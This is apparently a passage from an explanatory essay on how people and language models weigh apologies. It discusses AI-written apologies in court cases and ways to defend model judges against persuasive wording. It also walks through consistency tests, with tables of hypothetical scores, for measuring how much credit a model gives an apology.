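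$$\text{score for warmth} = \frac{\text{rating for a warm person}}{\text{rating for a warm person} + \text{rating for a cold person}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no information about which kind of person John is. If participants gave a rating of 8 for a warm person and 4 for a cold one, the score would be 0.67. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule with even starting odds, although ratings on a nine-point scale aren't probabilities.

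When a message was labelled as AI-assisted, readers took an apology as weaker evidence of warmth and an accusation as weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, the label lowered the warmth ratings of people who apologised or said thank you, but not of people who bragged or blamed. Readers therefore seem to discount an AI-assisted apology without treating it as a sign of bad character, which is sensible because AI makes apologies easier to write.

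But readers seldom know whether AI wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans emails in four scenarios. They told some participants that the sender had written the email, some that AI had generated it, some that it could be either, and some nothing about its origin. Those told nothing judged the sender about as favourably as those told that the sender had written the email, even though 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Molnar reports in The Conversation that across two such experiments, with more than 1,300 people, frequent AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else.

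Judges have begun to question whether apologies are sincere. After a New Zealand woman convicted of arson and assault sent letters of apology, Judge Tom Gilbert had two AI tools draft a letter expressing remorse. He thought hers obviously resembled the AI drafts and took 5% off her sentence instead of the 10% her lawyer wanted, according to Landymore in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*. The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* reports that she admitted using AI to "help". Her lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words themselves.

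A Canadian judge, Briana Hardwick, inferred AI help from the grammar, punctuation and vocabulary of an offender's statement. Castanet's *Judge suspects Kelowna prolific offender used AI to write court apology* reports that she accepted the sentiment as his own but was more troubled by the promises he had broken before. Those broken promises seem a better reason for doubt than good grammar. If courts treat good grammar as suspicious, an offender may lose credit whether he expresses himself well or badly.

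### What happens when a good apology is free

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) argues that the effort of writing a detailed apology used to suggest that the wrongdoer valued the relationship, and the detail used to show that she understood what she had done to the victim. With a chatbot, she can produce the same detail without the effort or the understanding.

Their argument about effort compares the work of writing an apology with the reward for it. Suppose leniency is worth 10 units of effort to any wrongdoer. Writing a thoughtful letter takes a reformed employee 4 units, because she has already gone over the harm in her mind, and takes an unreformed one 16. Only the reformed employee writes, so the letter is good evidence of reform. If a chatbot halves the effort for each, to 2 and 8, both write. The letter could separate them again only if judges cut the reward to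 somewhere between 2 and 8. If the chatbot reduces the effort to zero for both, no reward will separate them.

When writing takes little effort, judges have to be less generous if they want apologies to mean anything. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect this to hurt most the people who have no other way to show that they are trustworthy. An employee who started last month, for example, has little except her letter of apology, because she can't point to twenty years of clean expense claims.

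Chatbots could also help some sincere people, because wording already influences human readers. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Lev-Ari in which readers judged apologies with longer words to be more apologetic than versions with the same meaning in shorter words. A remorseful person who writes plainly is at a disadvantage with such readers, and a chatbot can remove that disadvantage. It can also improve an unremorseful person's apology, so a judge needs evidence other than the wording to tell the two apart.

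### Possible defences

The evidence suggests that asking a model to give reasons does not protect it against persuasion. In a test of one judge on one benchmark, Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the model repeated the persuasive language in its justification. Cai and colleagues also asked judges to reason before deciding, and plausible explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. Reasons may help a person who audits the decision later, but asking for them may also favour articulate wrongdoers, whose letters give the model more to quote.

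Warnings do somewhat better. When Hwang and colleagues told the same judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, the effects of pity and consistency shrank, but those of identity and reciprocity did not. Cai and colleagues told ten judges to decide conservatively, which raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average compared with explanations alone, though one model improved by 22.7 percentage points and another got slightly worse. A warning about apologies could also make a model dismiss real remorse, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

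Another option is to have the model propose a penalty from the facts alone, then read the wrongdoer's statement and propose another. In the closest test, Cai and colleagues had judges answer the question themselves before assessing the proposed answer, which raised rejection of wrong answers by 13%. But judges can be persuaded even on questions they can answer. On 70 easy questions, judges got 93% right by themselves, yet persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

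Hiding the wrongdoer's statement on a first pass and revealing it on a second would at least show how much the words changed the penalty, and an employer or court could limit that change. The first pass would also protect people who write badly, since the judge couldn't hold their prose against them. But if the judge stopped after the first pass, a wrongdoer whose only evidence of remorse was her statement would get no credit for remorse.

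Weighing conduct over words has the best rationale but has had almost no direct testing. *From Apology to Action* recommends judging repair by what agents do rather than how apologetic they sound. However, some agents in its games paid compensation and then defected, so conduct can mislead too. No study appears to have tested whether empty apologies earn less credit when a model judge is told to put verified conduct first.

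If the employee writes that she has repaid the $1,200, a model that reads only her letter can't verify the claim, so the owner would need to add his bank record to the file. This defence helps people who repay in silence or write a clumsy note. It could hurt someone who is sorry but has no savings, unless the judge also counts things she can do without savings, such as confessing early or making small regular payments.

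## Consistency tests: measuring the credit a model gives

Suppose a model recommends a punishment of 7 out of 10 for the employee with the taxi receipts, and 5.5 when the file also contains her letter of apology. The model has given her 1.5 points of credit for the letter. Before deciding whether that is too much, a researcher needs to know whether the model would give the same credit if somebody else had typed up the file.

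### What should stay the same

The credit should stay about the same if "invented the receipts" becomes "made up the receipts", if the letter comes after the owner's account instead of before it, if her name changes, or if the model reads the same file again. The scores themselves can change. For example, a harsher description of the fraud might raise both by half a point and leave the credit at 1.5.

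Suppose a model recommends 7.0 for both Emily and Lakisha when neither has apologised, but 5.5 for Emily and 6.3 for Lakisha when both have written the same apology letter. Lakisha gets less than half as much credit for the letter as Emily (0.7 against 1.5), but a fairness test that used only files without an apology would not detect this difference.

Reordering a file takes some care, because the order in which it presents events can suggest the order in which they happened. If moving the letter to the end suggests that she apologised only after an audit, it is reasonable for the model to give her less credit.

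A model can be right to give the same apology different credit in different decisions. An apology should count for less at a bail hearing than when a friend is deciding whether to trust the wrongdoer again. A consistency test therefore has to keep the decision, the facts and the person's history the same, and change only details that no reasonable person would consider relevant.

### How order and wording change moral judgments

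Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt offered two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". They swapped the labels, swapped the outcomes, replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", and made small changes to punctuation and phrasing, which gave 16 versions of each dilemma. None of the changes affected who would die in either outcome.

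| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels (average) | Answers changed, "A/B" labels (average) | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Mistral 7B changed its answer in 78% of dilemmas when the two outcomes swapped places, so it was mostly choosing by position or label. The models ran with a setting that lets the same prompt produce different answers, so some of the changes in the table would have happened without any rewording.

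The earlier experiment also listed sparing pets as "Case 1" about three times as often as sparing people, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets. Position can distort the results of a hiring audit in the same way.

The last column of the table is a very strict test. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 21% of its answers in an average version. If those changes had fallen on dilemmas at random, only about 3% of dilemmas would have kept the same answer in all 16 versions, but 12.6% did, so the changes must have been concentrated in certain dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar pattern in Reddit disputes. Edits changed 54% of a model's verdicts when it had originally said nobody was at fault, compared with 9% when it had blamed the other person. A test of apologies that uses only borderline cases will therefore make a model look less consistent than it usually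 is.

Newer models seem steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording. Every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. Madur also wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying details such as race, religion or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on three of the ten, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 on two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini on one. With extra reasoning, each model was inconsistent on one. But ten scenarios is very few, and a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same while a recommended punishment moves by a point or two.

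The way a researcher asks for the verdict can matter more than the wording of the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits to a post, such as adding an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without any edits. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23%, and so did moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. When the model received the post without instructions, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The 9% figure is less certain because another model inferred the verdicts from free-form answers. Still, credit measured with a rating scale may not appear when an employer pastes in the letter and asks what to do.

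A model's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model on moral arguments it had scored itself. The training reduced the share of its verdicts on ambiguous cases that changed when the options were reversed from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when it read the same dispute from each side, it still agreed with both narrators about as often as before (44% against 45%). Similarly, a model that took 1.5 points off for every apology, however empty, would pass every consistency test.

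A good judge should change its rating when a small edit changes a scenario's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios and had 374 people rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4. People rated campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and campaigning to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, the edits changed people's average ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.4.

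Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that many of the altered scenarios made little sense, including one where somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. The objection is fair for that scenario, but the prisoner example is clear. The models tested are old, and newer ones may well notice the difference. The equivalent check for apologies is to replace "I'm sorry I did it" with "I'm sorry you found out", which should sharply reduce the credit a model gives.

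### A test with invented numbers

The simplest way to measure credit is to write several versions of one file and compare the scores. Suppose a researcher writes six versions of the taxi case and asks a model to recommend a punishment from 0 to 10 for each. One version ends when the owner finds out. In the performative version, the employee tells a staff meeting that she is sorry for any upset, and the file reports no other change. In the full apology version, she admits in her letter that she invented the receipts, accepts the blame and promises to stop. All the scores are hypothetical.

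| What she does | Recommended punishment | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 7.0 | – |
| Performative apology | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Full apology | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Restitution | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Full apology and restitution | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Punishment served | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Each credit is the number of points by which the score falls below 7.0. The model should read each version in a separate conversation, to avoid the contrasts between versions that may have inflated Saim and Jiang's results.

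The performative apology earns 1.2 points, 80% of the full apology's 1.5. So most of the credit seems to come from her saying sorry at all, and only 0.3 points from the admission, the acceptance of blame and the promise. This would be worrying, since anyone can say sorry at a staff meeting.

Apology and restitution together earn 2.4 points, not the 3.5 that adding their separate credits would give. The overlap is

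$$1.5 + 2.0 - 2.4 = 1.1$$

so an apology is worth 1.5 points by itself but only 0.4 on top of restitution. The bottom of the scale can't explain this, because taking off 3.5 points would still leave a score of 3.5. Nor is it necessarily a fault, since people also tend to give less for an apology once the wrongdoer has paid.

The credit a model gives for served punishment depends on how it interprets "recommended punishment". If the phrase means everything she deserves for the fraud, a suspension she has already served shouldn't change the score. If it means further punishment, and the suspension was about what she deserved, the score should fall nearly to zero. A score of 5.6 fits neither reading well. The researcher should ask explicitly about further punishment, and ask about trust separately.

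Six versions can't show every overlap between apology, restitution and punishment. A full factorial design, which includes every combination, would cross three kinds of apology (none, performative and full) with restitution or none, and punishment served or not, for 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. It would show, for example, whether the model still gives credit for an apology after she has served a suspension. The researcher would also need many other cases, because a model might treat expense fraud differently from an insult or an assault.

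### Measuring the spread

The researcher can test how much a credit depends on wording by writing the whole set of versions in several ways and calculating the credit for each. The table continues the invented example with five wordings, and each score is an average over ten runs.

| Wording | No response | Performative apology | Full apology | Credit, performative | Credit, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
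| 1 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Average | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If $c_k$ is the credit in wording $k$, $\bar{c}$ is the average credit and $K$ is the number of wordings, the spread is the standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_k-\bar{c})^2}$$

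This comes to 0.16 for the full apology and 0.68 for the performative one. The full apology receives between 1.3 and 1.7 points in every wording, while the performative apology receives almost none in one wording and more than the full apology in another. The 80% figure is therefore an average that few wordings come near.

The performative apology's lower average may not mean much either. The gap between the two credits averages 0.3 points across only five wordings, ranging from −0.4 to 1.2. Its standard error is about 0.27, so the true gap could easily be zero.

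Some spread comes from the model's ordinary inconsistency. If a single score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a credit based on ten runs of each version varies by about

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}} \approx 0.22$$

even if the wording makes no difference. The full apology's spread of 0.16 is within that range, so there is no sign that wording affects its credit. The performative apology's spread is about three times as large, so wording almost certainly does affect it.

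The test is fair only if the wordings mean the same thing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies whether models put a living being ahead of an object, checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, kept the task's constraints, read naturally, and really changed the wording. On 262 questions that passed, paraphrasing caused no reliable shift in any of the four models.

The researcher should also vary the wording of the apology, since a model may respond to one particular phrase. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) varies the wording of a different cue, the user's stated preference. In a triage task, GPT-5.2 favoured the young in 57% of trials. When the user preferred saving the young, stated in eleven phrasings, this rose to between 79% and 94%. When the user preferred saving the old, it also rose, to between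 63% and 78%. Since this unexpected rise occurred with every phrasing, it can't be due to one particular sentence. A study of apologies could likewise report the range of each credit across phrasings.

### Comparing the model with people

A matched human sample is a group of people who read the same files as the model and answer the same question on the same scale. Each person should read only one version of a case, assigned at random.

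This takes a lot of people. If their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and 100 people read each version, the 95% margin on a credit is

$$1.96 \times 2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}} \approx 0.55$$

Suppose these people give 1.0 point for the full apology. The plausible range is then 0.45 to 1.55, which includes the model's 1.5, so we couldn't tell whether the model was more forgiving. With 400 people per version, the margin falls to 0.28 and the range no longer includes 1.5. Fewer people are needed if each reads several different cases, one version of each.

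Dillion and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's repeated answers varied much less than different people's answers. Running a model 400 times therefore can't replace asking 400 people. More runs give a more precise estimate of that model's average, but they don't show how much people disagree.

People should also read all the wordings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which shows models each pair of wrongs in both orders, notes that order and wording shift human moral judgments too. If people's average credit for the performative apology also changes by a point between wordings, the model's change is a poor reason to prefer a human judge.

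The comparison should be between credits, because models differ in overall harshness. In *StereoTales* (2026), Gemini and Gemma models almost always rated stereotypes as less harmful than people did, and much of the difference between model families disappeared once the researchers subtracted each rater's average. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates harshness directly by placing nine models on a hate-speech scale calibrated on people. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. Neither gap in harshness shows that a model gives too much or too little credit for an apology.

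However, subtraction doesn't correct for a model that gives more extreme ratings than people do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two ChatGPT models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Both models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, are now old, but a newer one could have the same tendency, which would exaggerate the measured credit.

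One remedy is to compare the credit with the effect of changing the offence. Suppose the model recommends 4 for a $100 fraud and 7 for the $1,200 one, while people recommend 5 and 7. The model's credit of 1.5 points for an apology and people's credit of 1.0 are then each half the difference between their recommendations for the two frauds.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* comes close to this kind of test. It changed one detail at a time, ran each prompt ten times in separate chats, and compared the shift in the models' answers with the shift earlier studies had found in people. People rated someone's morality 0.5 points higher when that person became a victim, while the models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher. But the people had read different vignettes, which may explain part of the gap. The models' answers also varied from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Flash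 awarded between $20 million and $325 million in the same discrimination case, and ten runs are too few for a reliable average when answers differ that much.

Some models in that experiment refused to answer, particularly when the vignette described a sexual assault, and the averages excluded those runs. A test of apologies should report refusals for each version, because a refusal to punish a remorseful person may be leniency that the average does not count.

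### Errors in the design

An apology usually contains information as well as regret. If the employee writes that she was behind on her rent, the model may recommend less punishment for that reason. It may also treat her admission as evidence against her, as some simulated jurors did. The solution is to put the facts in every version of the file. Each version would state that she invented the receipts and has told the owner so, and only some would add that she is sorry.

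The letter also makes the file longer. A model might become more lenient just because it has read more about her, or because the fraud takes up a smaller share of the text. To check, the researcher can instead add a letter of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the holiday rota. If that letter produces 0.4 points of credit, only 1.1 of the full apology's 1.5 points come from the apology itself.

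Coarse scores can hide a difference or create one. In the Ohio State comparison, one model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. The contrast is partly unfair because the human ratings were averages over hundreds of people, which can take almost any value. If the model in the invented test had rounded its scores to whole numbers, the performative apology (5.8), the full apology (5.5) and the served punishment (5.6) would all have scored 6. Restitution would have scored 5 with or without an apology. The researcher would have concluded that an empty apology earns as much credit as a full one, and that apologising after repayment earns none.

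Asking for decimals or weeks of suspension may help. The choice of scale also affects how closely models agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had twelve graduate students and several models score the same 150 items, some of them moral choices, on three scales. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale. The study measured agreement on scores, not credits, so it would be useful to repeat part of an apology test on a second scale.

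Finally, the case may be in the model's training data. Psychologists' burglary and prejudice vignettes appear in published papers, often next to the results, so a model could reproduce the human pattern without being able to extend it to a new case. Schröder and colleagues suspect that this is why models matched people so well on the original 30 scenarios. Changing the names and sums of money makes recall less likely but leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Writing new cases and running the published ones alongside them is safer. If the model gives human-like credit for the burglar's letter but not for a new letter with the same features, it has probably learned the published result.
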